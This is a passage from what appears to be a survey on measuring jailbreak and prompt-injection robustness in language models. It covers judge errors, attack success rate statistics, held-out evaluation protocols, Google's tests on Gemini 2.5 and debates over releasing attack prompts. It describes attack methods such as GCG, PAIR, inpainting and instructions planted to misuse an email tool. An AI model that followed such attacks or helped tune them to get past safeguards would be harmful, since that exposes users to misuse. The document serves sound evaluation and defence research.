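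The researchers then gave four other judges a subset of 2,746 flagged responses, half of them harmful, so that guessing would score 50%. The judges averaged only slightly above 50%, and changing the threshold did not help much. For one judge, JailJudge, the probability that a random harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than a random harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

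Earlier studies found that judges agree closely with people. This is compatible with the result from Schwinn and colleagues, who tested only responses that the first judge had flagged as harmful. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 responses. The judge correctly recognises 9,900 as refusals and flags the other 100, of which 22 are harmful. It is right about 99.2% of all responses but only 22% of the flagged ones. Flagged responses are counted as successes in the attack success rate (ASR), so the result matters for ASR even though it doesn't measure a judge's overall accuracy. Nobody labelled the unflagged responses, so the study can't show how many real successes the first judge missed.

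Combining judges does not reliably help because they tend to make the same mistakes. On responses that the three other judges all got wrong, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. Schwinn and colleagues also selected the 41 behaviours that were easiest to judge, but this raised average accuracy to only 70%. A benchmark limited to these behaviours would also leave the others untested.

### Judges that look for evidence

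JailMeter tries to remove irrelevant text before judging a response. One language model splits the response into pieces, and another selects those relevant to the original request. Two more models score the selection for relevance and conciseness, and the selection is revised until its combined score stops improving. A final model judges whether the selected text fully answers the request.

To test it, Huang and colleagues ran 11 attacks on GPT-4o mini with 60 harmful questions, discarded answers that contained refusal phrases, and labelled 330 of the remaining answers by hand. In the table, precision is the share of a judge's "success" verdicts that were correct, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge marked as successes.

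| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 77.9% | 0% | 0% |
| JailbreakRadar's judge | 29.1% | 23.6% | 98.6% |
| StrongREJECT scoring | 80.9% | 69.2% | 25.7% |
| HarmBench's judging prompt | 79.7% | 52.7% | 80.8% |
| JailMeter, final model alone | 87.9% | 71.4% | 75.3% |
| JailMeter, complete | 97.3% | 93.2% | 94.5% |

The first row shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure. The published figures imply that 73 of the 330 answers were successes, so a judge that never reported a success would be right 77.9% of the time, the same accuracy as the method in that row.

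The comparison probably overstates JailMeter's advantage over the other judges. Its designers built the test set and chose the criterion, which was whether the response completely answered the original question. Some of the other judges test for toxicity or policy violations instead. All the answers also came from one target model.

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) reverses the judge's task in a "semantic reconstruction game". A language model sees only the response and infers the request it answers. Another call to the model produces five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. The model then compares the reconstruction with each decoy in turn and picks whichever matches the original request, or neither. The attack counts as successful if the reconstruction wins at least three of the five comparisons. A response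 to a prompt that has drifted from the original request should lose, because its reconstruction would ask for something else.

The game rarely mistakes a refusal for a success. On a scale from 0 (always right) to 1 (always wrong), its average error on three kinds of human-labelled refusal was at most 0.012. On answers that fulfilled the request, its error was 0.43 for substantive answers and 0.52 for incomplete ones. Davis and colleagues accept these missed successes to avoid false ones, but an evaluator who wants to show that a model is safe needs to avoid both.

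They also derive bounds on the true success rate *φ*. Let *r* be the share of responses that reveal the request, after allowing for mistakes in the comparisons. If at most a share *α* of successful responses hide the request and at most a share *β* of failed ones reveal it, then

$$\frac{r-\beta}{1-\beta}\le\varphi\le\frac{r}{1-\alpha}.$$

With *r* = 0.30, *α* = 0.40 and *β* = 0.02, the true rate lies between 29% and 50%. Davis and colleagues measured about the same *α* for substantive answers, so most of the uncertainty comes from missed successes.

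The game's scores also depend less on which model judges. Davis and colleagues attacked Qwen2-7B with I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, and asked three small models directly whether each response complied. The reported ASR was 6% with Qwen 3.5, 10% with Ministral 3 and 88% with Gemma 4. When the same models judged with the game, it was between 36% and 48%. However, Davis and colleagues ran a separate attack for each judge and used that judge inside the attack, so some of the 82-point spread may come from the attacks rather than the verdicts.

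### Success over many attempts

Most attack papers count a behaviour as broken if any attempt succeeds, so the rate rises with the number of attempts. To compare attacks with different budgets, an evaluator can calculate what a smaller budget would have achieved. If *k* of *m* responses for a behaviour are successes, the expected success rate with *n* attempts is

$$\mathrm{EASR}(n)=1-\frac{\binom{m-k}{n}}{\binom{m}{n}}.$$

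The fraction is the probability that *n* responses drawn from the *m* without replacement are all failures. With 2 successes in 100 responses, the expected success rate is 2% for one attempt, 19% for 10 and 75% for 50. An attack with 50 attempts fails only if both successes are among the 50 responses not drawn, which has probability 50/100 × 49/99, or about 25%.

A common shortcut, 1 − (1 − *k*/*m*)ⁿ, gives only 64% for 50 attempts. Limbach and colleagues explain in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* that its estimates are too low on average because *k*/*m* is itself an estimate. The exact formula avoids this bias but can't be used for more attempts than the evaluator made.

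Evaluators have to calculate the chance of success over repeated attempts for each behaviour before averaging. Suppose every behaviour has a 2% chance of success per attempt. After 50 independent attempts, the attack will have broken about 64% of the behaviours. If half the behaviours have a 4% chance and the other half have none, the average chance per attempt is still 2%, but the attack will have broken only about 44% of the behaviours.

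Sending a harmful request repeatedly can get a harmful answer without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times each, at the default randomness setting of a popular program for running models. With one answer per request, the ASR was 0% under all three of their judges. With 100 answers, it was 100% when judged by refusal phrases, 80% by a fine-tuned classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated about 42%, without a formal labelling procedure. An attack that makes 100 attempts therefore needs a baseline in which each plain request is also sent 100 times. If the attack's ASR were 60% when judged by Qwen3-30B, it would have added 10 percentage points to that baseline, but subtracting the single-answer baseline would give 60.

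Judge errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, it has a 39.5% chance of accepting at least one of 50 failed attempts, and a 99.4% chance with 512. Limbach and colleagues point out that the ASR therefore approaches 100% as attempts increase, however weak the attack is.

### Correcting for the judge's precision

One response is to have people check a sample of the judge's positive verdicts and estimate the precision *p*, the probability that a positive verdict is right. If a behaviour has *K* positive verdicts, the probability that at least one is right is

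$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With *p* = 0.3, a behaviour with one positive verdict counts as 0.30 of a success, and a behaviour with five counts as 0.83. The corrected ASR is the average of these values over all behaviours. If four behaviours have 0, 1, 5 and 20 positive verdicts, the uncorrected ASR is 75% and the corrected ASR is 53%.

Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction in their main comparison, multiplying the ASR by the precision. That would give 22.5% in this example, because it assumes every broken behaviour had only one positive verdict. With this correction, Best-of-N fell from the highest ASR in the comparison to the lowest. They also advise evaluators to collect several positive verdicts per behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

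The formula with *K* assumes that *p* is the same for every behaviour and that the judge's errors are independent. Both assumptions fail if the judge keeps making the same mistake about one behaviour, for example because the model always gives the same off-topic answer. In the extreme case, every verdict is right for 30% of behaviours and wrong for the other 70%. A behaviour with five positive verdicts should then count as 0.30, the same as a behaviour with one, instead of 0.83. Schwinn and colleagues found that judge accuracy varied considerably between behaviours, so the corrected rate may often still be too high. It can also be too low, because it ignores successes that the judge missed.

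When a judge gives few positive verdicts, people can check all of them. Limbach and colleagues did this for inpainting, in which a diffusion model fills in a prompt for a fixed harmful response, against the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B. StrongREJECT scored 65 responses above 0.8, for an ASR of 36.7% (22 of 60 behaviours). One of the researchers labelled all 65 without knowing which attack or defence had produced them, and the ASR fell to 11.7% (7 of 60). The judge's figure was 25 percentage points, or 213%, higher. This was the largest error they found, and it depends on one person's labels.

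### One attack, two published rates

In February 2026, Hu and colleagues reported that inpainting succeeded on 88% of behaviours against a model with continuous adversarial training (CAT). In June, Limbach and colleagues reported success rates of 12% on 60 behaviours and 23% on 40 others. The two teams share a member, worked at the same university and used the same attack library.

Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if its StrongREJECT score was above 0.5, while Limbach and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8. Limbach and colleagues' June paper also lists results at 0.5, so the two papers can be compared at that threshold. The table combines the June paper's two groups of behaviours, weighted by size.

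| Model | February, threshold 0.5 | June, threshold 0.5 | June, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B | 98% | 94% | 55% |
| Circuit breakers | 92% | 84% | 29% |
| Latent adversarial training | 94% | 79% | 19% |
| CAT | 88% | 71% | 16% |

For CAT, the threshold accounts for 55 of the 72 percentage points by which the two papers' results differ. The remaining 17 are not due to the choice of behaviours, because both teams used the same 100 from JailbreakBench.

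The two teams tested different CAT models. Hu and colleagues trained their own from Llama-3-8B with a modified recipe, which dropped the limits on the loss and in effect removed the limit on the size of the perturbation. Limbach and colleagues used a public model, which they describe as a version of Llama 3 in their text but list as a version of Llama-2-7B in their sources. This difference could matter, but it can't be the whole explanation. Both teams tested the same public versions of the other three models, and the June rates at 0.5 were lower for those too, by 4, 8 and 15 points. Whatever lowered those rates probably lowered the rate for CAT as well.

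The number of attempts is one possible explanation for Hu and colleagues' higher rates. Limbach and colleagues made 512 attempts per behaviour. Hu and colleagues report using 1,024 prompts but don't specify whether that is per behaviour or in total. If it is the total, they made only about ten attempts per behaviour, which makes their higher rates even harder to explain.

If it means per behaviour, the extra attempts could account for some of the gap. A behaviour that withstands 512 independent attempts with probability *f* withstands 1,024 with probability *f*². The average of *f*² over all behaviours is at least the square of the average of *f*. In June, 29% of behaviours withstood the attack on CAT, so doubling the attempts should leave at least 0.29², or 8%, unbroken. The expected ASR is therefore at most 92%, and the February figure of 88% is within that limit. For latent adversarial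 training, the limit is 96% and the February figure is 94%. But an attack reaches these limits only if all behaviours are equally hard, and some are clearly much harder than others, so the extra attempts are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The attack itself may also have differed. Limbach and colleagues found a bug in the original inpainting code and used a corrected version. Hu and colleagues don't mention the bug, and neither paper measures its effect. Hu and colleagues also don't name the diffusion model that generated their test prompts, although earlier tests had shown that some diffusion models are far better at this than others. Random variation probably played a smaller part. For inpainting against circuit breakers, the June paper reports a success rate of 36.7% with 128 attempts in one place and 32% with 512 in another. More attempts can't lower the rate within one set of responses,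 so these figures seem to come from separate runs.

The 88% is therefore best read as the share of behaviours for which StrongREJECT scored at least one response above 0.5. The share with a genuinely harmful response is probably lower, since most positive verdicts on circuit breakers were wrong even at 0.8, but nobody has published human labels for the CAT model. Hu and colleagues' main comparison of 88% for CAT with 32% for their own method is more reliable, because both figures come from the same threshold and the same attack. It could still be misleading if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's.

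### When two success rates are comparable

Nguyen and colleagues borrow a distinction from a 2025 paper by Chouldechova and colleagues between rates that measure different things and rates that measure the same thing with different accuracy. Rates at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 measure different things, so even a perfect judge would not make them comparable. False positives make a rate less accurate, and better judges or human labels can reduce them.

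The choice of success threshold can change which attack looks best. In the June paper, Best-of-N and Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to write attacks, both succeeded on all 60 training behaviours against Qwen2.5-32B at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.8, Best-of-N succeeded on 45% and Jailbreak-R1 on 85%.

Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which hides a request inside layers of fiction, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. Against Vicuna-7B, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request, and the rewriting attack succeeded on 64% with up to 25 answers. With at most five answers per request for both, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack's separate starting points from five to one, so the number of answers may not be the only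 cause.

Two papers that name the same judge may have measured different things. Schwinn and colleagues used a fine-tuned StrongREJECT model, while Huang and colleagues gave the scoring instructions to GPT-4o mini and Nguyen and colleagues gave them to Qwen3-30B. When Davis and colleagues tried the same instructions with three small models, the reported ASR of PAIR was 26%, 88% or 92%, depending on the model. Each model had also guided its own run of the attack, so the scoring may not account for all of the difference.

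Two published rates are directly comparable only if the papers use the same goals, judge (including its underlying model and threshold), number of attempts and rule for choosing among them. Comparing attacks also requires the same target and sampling settings. Few pairs of papers meet all these conditions. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, who argue that evaluators should report how success varies across configurations instead of the rate for one.

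Limbach and colleagues propose a single score that averages expected success over all thresholds and all numbers of attempts up to the budget. With a budget of four attempts per behaviour and a threshold of 0.5, the ASR is zero if every response scores 0.49, but 100% if one response per behaviour scores 0.51 and the others score zero. The averaged scores are 0.49 and 0.32, so the first case now ranks higher. Averaging removes the jump at the threshold, but it also merges severity and effort into one number and does not correct errors in the judge's scores.

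Publishing the judge's score for every response would be more useful, because anyone could then recalculate the rates for a common threshold and number of attempts. The two inpainting results could be compared only because Limbach and colleagues had included a table at a threshold they did not recommend.

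## Evaluation protocols when the attacker may send any input

An evaluation protocol fixes the goals, the judge and the number of attempts before a test begins, so that others can compare the results. Protocols for language models have changed a lot since 2021, but each version has left some important choices to the evaluator.

### From altered test items to trained attackers

Early robustness tests for text classifiers, such as AdvGLUE, altered the items of a labelled dataset. Anyone could score a new model on the same items, but nobody tested text far from them. Chen and colleagues also criticised this research in 2023 for focusing on attack algorithms and revealing too little about the models.

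Testing a chat model requires no labelled items, and at first nearly every research group designed its own test. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different set-ups in ten papers on automated attacks. Their benchmark, HarmBench, fixed the list of behaviours, the length of the response and the judge. They ran 18 attacks on 33 models under the same conditions. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though each attack had a low success rate on at least one model. Robustness varied much more between model families than between small and large members of the same family, so results for one family do not reliably predict results for another.

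HarmBench evaluates only the model's most likely response to each prompt. This makes the test repeatable, but it leaves out an attacker who sends the same prompt many times. HarmBench also uses standard attacks that are not adapted to particular defences.

Chao and colleagues left attacks unstandardised in JailbreakBench because an adaptive attack has to differ from one defence to the next. They fixed the behaviours, the judge and the code for several defences, and asked researchers to submit their prompts so that others could rerun them. In their own first test of the defences, however, they only reused prompts that had worked on undefended models. GCG's prompts succeeded on 80% of behaviours against Vicuna-13B, but on only 3% once a filter for improbable text was added. PAIR's fluent prompts succeeded on 69% with or without the filter, so an evaluation using only GCG would have overestimated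 the filter's protection.

JailbreakBench also records how many queries an attack needs, but these counts can be misleading. On Llama-2-7B, GCG needed 256,000 queries per behaviour, and an attack based on random search needed 25. The second figure leaves out the queries its designers had already spent finding a good starting suffix and a prompt template.

Trained attackers made it necessary to split the behaviours into training and held-out sets. Limbach and colleagues, in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, kept 40 of JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours out of their attacker's training and gave nearly every attack the same budget. Nasr and colleagues added human testers, who found 265 successful attacks against one prompt-based defence and 178 against another. People find weaknesses that automated searches miss, but an evaluator can't repeat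 their search with a different random seed or hold their effort constant.

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, treat a success rate as a joint property of the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of requests and the judge. They tested 11 models, 20 attacks and nine defences with three judges, and published the individual outputs, which contain details lost in an average. A low success rate sometimes meant that the model had failed to carry out a disguised request, not that it had recognised the harm. Some defences turned a safe answer into a harmful one. Leaving out a single method could also reverse the ranking of attack categories.

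### Four things to hold out

Holding something out means keeping it from the people building a defence or an attack until the final test. What evaluators need to hold out depends on the conclusion they want to draw.

If developers train a defence on the test behaviours, a low attack success rate doesn't show that the model will refuse other harmful requests. Mazeika and colleagues therefore forbid tuning on HarmBench's test behaviours or on any that mean the same thing. Training on one benchmark and testing on another is not always enough, because some benchmarks share behaviours.

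An evaluator can hold out a tool from the training of an agent that uses tools. Shi and colleagues at Google trained Gemini 2.5 on planted instructions that misuse an email tool, among others, but kept a calendar tool out of the training. The table gives success rates for attacks optimised on Gemini 2.0 and then again from scratch on Gemini 2.5. TAP uses a language model to write and refine prompts, while Actor-Critic uses a second model to suggest the improvements. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that help.

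| Attack | Email tool, used in training | Calendar tool, held out |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The improvement carried over to the new tool against the two weaker attacks but almost disappeared against TAP, the strongest. A test on the email tool alone would have suggested that training had roughly halved TAP's success.

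A model can be trained to resist one kind of attack without becoming robust to others, so a good result against that attack doesn't show that the model resists jailbreaks in general. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model with a method called R2D2, which keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts, updates them with GCG as the model changes, and trains the model to refuse them. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of behaviours, compared with about 30% for the next most robust model. The gains were smaller against PAIR, TAP and another attack in which a language model writes the prompts.

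Google's table has the same limitation, because Google derived the training prompts for Gemini 2.5 from the same three attacks it later used to test the model. Rerunning an attack algorithm produces new prompts but not a new family of attack. The strongest evidence for a defence would come from an attack that works differently and that the defence's developers had never used.

**Source models.** Testing a filter requires attack prompts from at least one source model that played no part in building it. If a developer trains a filter on prompts optimised on one open model and tests it with more prompts from that model, a low attack success rate doesn't show that the filter will stop attacks prepared on a different model. Wu and colleagues used a single surrogate, Qwen2.5-14B, and also built their prompt generator from a Qwen2.5-14B model, so other sources might give a different ranking of their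 targets.

**Target models.** If an attack's designers chose its settings by trying them on the target model, success shows only that they could fit the attack to that model, not that it will work on others. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in image classification, where researchers had tested new attacks so often on the same two defended models that some attacks may have overfitted to them. JailbreakBench recommends that everyone submit prompts for Vicuna and Llama-2, which makes comparisons easier but risks the same problem.

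Chao and colleagues also bar attacks and defences from using JailbreakBench's judge, because a method tuned to a judge may exploit the judge's mistakes. Limbach and colleagues used one judge both to train their attacker and to score it, so they checked the results with a second judge and with human labels.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company has a chat assistant with safety training and a filter on both prompts and answers. All the figures below are invented.

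The evaluator first writes down the threat model. The attacker has an ordinary account, sees only the assistant's final text and knows how the filter works, but has no access to the weights. For each behaviour, the attacker may send 500 prompts, which the evaluator divides equally among five tests:

- The plain request, sent 100 times, gives the baseline.
- The data-dependent attack uses a model trained on published jailbreaks and on records of earlier attacks on the assistant.
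- The data-free attack is inpainting with a diffusion model.
- The transfer attack optimises prompts on two open models from different families, each with a copy of the filter. The 100 prompts that rank highest there go to the assistant unchanged.
- The adaptive attack searches on the assistant itself, and every query in the search counts towards the 100.

The evaluator first runs both attacks on 50 validation behaviours. The transfer attack succeeds on ten and the adaptive attack on only seven, which suggests that the adaptive search is too weak. The evaluator changes the adaptive search to start from the best transferred prompts, then freezes all settings before looking at the 200 test behaviours. If the evaluator had made this change after seeing the test results, the test behaviours would no longer have been held out.

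Each test runs three times with different random seeds chosen in advance. A judge not used in the attacks flags successful responses, and people confirm at least one flagged response for every behaviour counted as broken. The table gives averages over the three runs.

| Test | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 20% | 2% |
| Data-dependent attack | 74% | 8% |
| Data-free attack | 81% | 17% |
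| Transfer attack | 55% | 12% |
| Adaptive attack | 86% | 22% |
| Best-of-all ASR | 95% | 30.5% |

With the defence, at least one test broke 62 of the 200 behaviours in the first run, 57 in the second and 64 in the third, an average of 61. For a rate *p* measured on *n* behaviours, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With *p* = 0.305 and *n* = 200, this gives an interval of 24.1% to 36.9%. Using *n* = 600 would shrink the margin from 6.4 points to 3.7, but it would be wrong because the three runs repeat the same 200 behaviours. The evaluator also should not count a behaviour as broken if any of the three runs broke it. That might raise the rate to 39%, but it would describe an attacker with 1,500 attempts instead of 500.

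The interval reflects only chance variation in which behaviours are on the list, and it is valid only if they are a fair sample of the ones the company cares about. It does not account for attacks that nobody tried, so the company cannot present 36.9% as an upper limit.

The lowest attack figure, 8%, is also the least informative. If the filter's developers trained it on published jailbreaks, this attack family was not held out. A report based only on known jailbreaks would have made the assistant look almost four times as safe as the best-of-all figure does. The data-free attack did twice as well without any examples, so keeping the company's records secret would offer little protection. The gap between 12% and 22% suggests that access to the assistant's replies helps an attacker, although the adaptive search could also start from the transferred prompts.

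The defence makes the assistant refuse more harmless requests. The evaluator tested 200 such requests about the same topics, and the assistant refused 18 without the defence and 42 with it, an increase of 12 percentage points (95% interval roughly 7 to 17). The defence caused 28 new refusals and removed four. The company must decide whether this increase is acceptable. On 1,000 ordinary requests, refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.5%, so most users would hardly notice, but people who ask about medicines or computer security might.

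The check for refusals of harmless requests needs a stricter limit than some benchmarks set. Chao and colleagues flag a defence only if the model refuses more than 90% of their harmless requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused over 60% of those requests without any added defence.

Finally, the company gives outside testers a description of the defence and an easy way to query the system, as Nasr and colleagues recommend. It reports the testers' successes separately from those of automated attacks, because nobody knows how many automated attempts are equivalent to an hour of human work.

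### How Google tested Gemini

Google's tests of Gemini 2.5, published in May 2025, resemble this protocol in some ways. Shi and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against successive versions of the model. For each scenario, they wrote 2,000 artificial conversations and divided them into training, validation and test sets. They also reported how many queries each attack needed. An attack succeeded only if the model called a particular function with the user's private data, so software could check the result exactly, without a language model as judge.

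These rates don't mean the same thing as those in the worked example. Google measured the share of conversations in which one planted instruction worked, while a jailbreak benchmark measures the share of behaviours for which at least one of many prompts worked. A rate of 94.6% on Google's test means an attacker could write a single message and use it successfully against almost every user in that scenario, so it can't be compared with 94.6% on JailbreakBench.

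Google also chose the best trigger by its success on the test conversations, whereas the method in the worked example would use the validation set. This favours the attacker slightly, probably by at most about four percentage points, because each attack produced fewer than 20 triggers and there were 500 test conversations.

Three differences matter more. Google tested the model without the safeguards that its products add, so the attack success rates do not measure the risk to users. It reported a success rate for each attack but no best-of-all rate or confidence interval. It also relied on automated attacks, because manual testing could not keep up with the pace of development. Human testers might well have found more, as they did for Nasr and colleagues.

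Shi and colleagues cite Gemini 2.5's high score on LMArena, a public ranking of chat models, to address whether the training made the model worse. The score is evidence of general quality, but it would hardly reveal whether the model had become reluctant to share private data when its user wanted it to.

OpenAI's tests with *GPT-Red* (2026) share another weakness of Google's, because the attack family was not held out.

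### Should there be one standard attack?

Image researchers have had a standard attack since 2020, when Croce and Hein published *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Croce and Hein blamed many false claims of robustness on badly tuned tests. A common attack changes an image in many small steps along the gradient. If the evaluator chooses the step size poorly, the attack fails and the model looks robust.

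Their AutoAttack adjusts the step size itself. It starts with large steps, checks its progress at set points and halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have helped, or if the best result has stopped improving. It also uses a loss that a model can't distort by being overconfident. If *z* holds the model's scores for the classes and *y* is the correct class, the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

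where *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose the scores are 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. The loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the model's decisions, but the probability of the first class becomes so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and the attack stalls. The DLR loss is still −0.5, so the search can continue.

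AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein tested it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. The measured robustness was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and in 13 cases the drop was more than 10%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool.

There is a strong case for something similar for chat models. An evaluator can't accidentally or deliberately weaken an attack that has no settings, and everyone's results are comparable. Waiting for outsiders to attack each defence has not worked well. Croce and colleagues say that RobustML, an earlier image benchmark, depended entirely on such evaluations and received too few.

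AutoAttack works partly because RobustBench excludes defences that the attack can't evaluate. The benchmark accepts only classifiers that have useful gradients, give the same output for the same input and run no optimisation while answering. Many chat services would fail the first two conditions, since they use filters that only block or allow a text and they sample their answers at random. A standard attack on such systems has to work from outputs alone.

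Limbach and colleagues propose their trained attacker as a standard attack. It can attack a model and its filter together, which they could not do with GCG. On the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B, adding a filter reduced the attacker's success rate on the test behaviours from 72% to 57%. Plain inpainting had a success rate of only 20% with the filter. These results are good, but they come from the attacker's designers, and a standard attack would need a broad test like the one Croce and Hein ran on other people's defences.

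The main worry is that developers will fit their defences to the standard. Nasr and colleagues say that automated attacks should not become a target for defences. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) shows how a high success rate in the benchmark can mislead. At the default setting, AutoAttack changes images so much that simple detectors catch almost all of them. Other existing attacks did better than AutoAttack against such a defence. A chat developer could similarly train a filter to recognise the style of one standard attacker.

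RobustBench deals with this by flagging AutoAttack results that may be unreliable and by listing the lowest robustness that any attack has found in a separate column of its table. For the top model in an early version of the table, that column listed a robust accuracy of 66.56%, compared with 66.58% under AutoAttack. This close agreement is less reassuring because the lower figure came from the defence's own designers.

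Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, not the ultimate attack, and a standard attack for chat models makes most sense in the same role. A defence that fails it needs no further testing, but one that passes should also be tested with an attack designed against it, and the two results should be reported side by side. The objection that a standard encourages overfitting is an objection to using only the standard attack. Developers could also help by promising not to train on it, though outsiders would find this hard to check.

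### Cost, repeatability and release

The worked example needs 600,000 responses from the assistant (200 behaviours, 500 attempts, three runs, with and without the defence), not counting the judge or the surrogate models. White-box attacks can also be slow. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on one A100 processor to make one GCG prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, 200 behaviours take 67 hours per run. An evaluator with less money should reduce the number of attempts and say so, because readers can easily see how that weakens the claim. Dropping the adaptive attack saves more, but readers may not notice the gap it leaves.

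Tests on a hosted model are hard to repeat because the operator can change the model at any time. In JailbreakBench, a well-known role-play prompt succeeded on 90% of behaviours against Vicuna but on none against GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked it. Results can also vary between runs when nothing has changed, and Xu and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for ignoring whether an attack works consistently. A report should therefore give the model version, the test dates and the spread of results between runs.

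Publishing the attack would make a test easiest to repeat, but researchers disagree about how much to release. Chao and colleagues publish their prompts, after first showing them to leading AI companies. They argue that most attack code is already public, that search engines can supply most of the harmful information, and that developers can train on the prompts to make models safer. Limbach and colleagues plan to release their code and trained attackers without restrictions but withhold the prompts, because anyone can use a prompt without skill or computing power.

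The second policy protects against the least capable attackers. But a trained attacker model can write prompts for goals that are not on any existing list, so releasing it may help a capable attacker more than releasing a fixed set of prompts would. Nasr and colleagues defend publishing their methods by arguing that secrecy would leave people relying on defences that don't work. That argument is strongest for describing how an attack works and for giving tools to evaluators. It doesn't require making every working prompt public.

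Also, once developers train on published attack prompts, as Chao and colleagues hope they will, those prompts can no longer serve as a held-out test. A benchmark that publishes its attacks therefore needs a steady supply of new ones or a second, private set.
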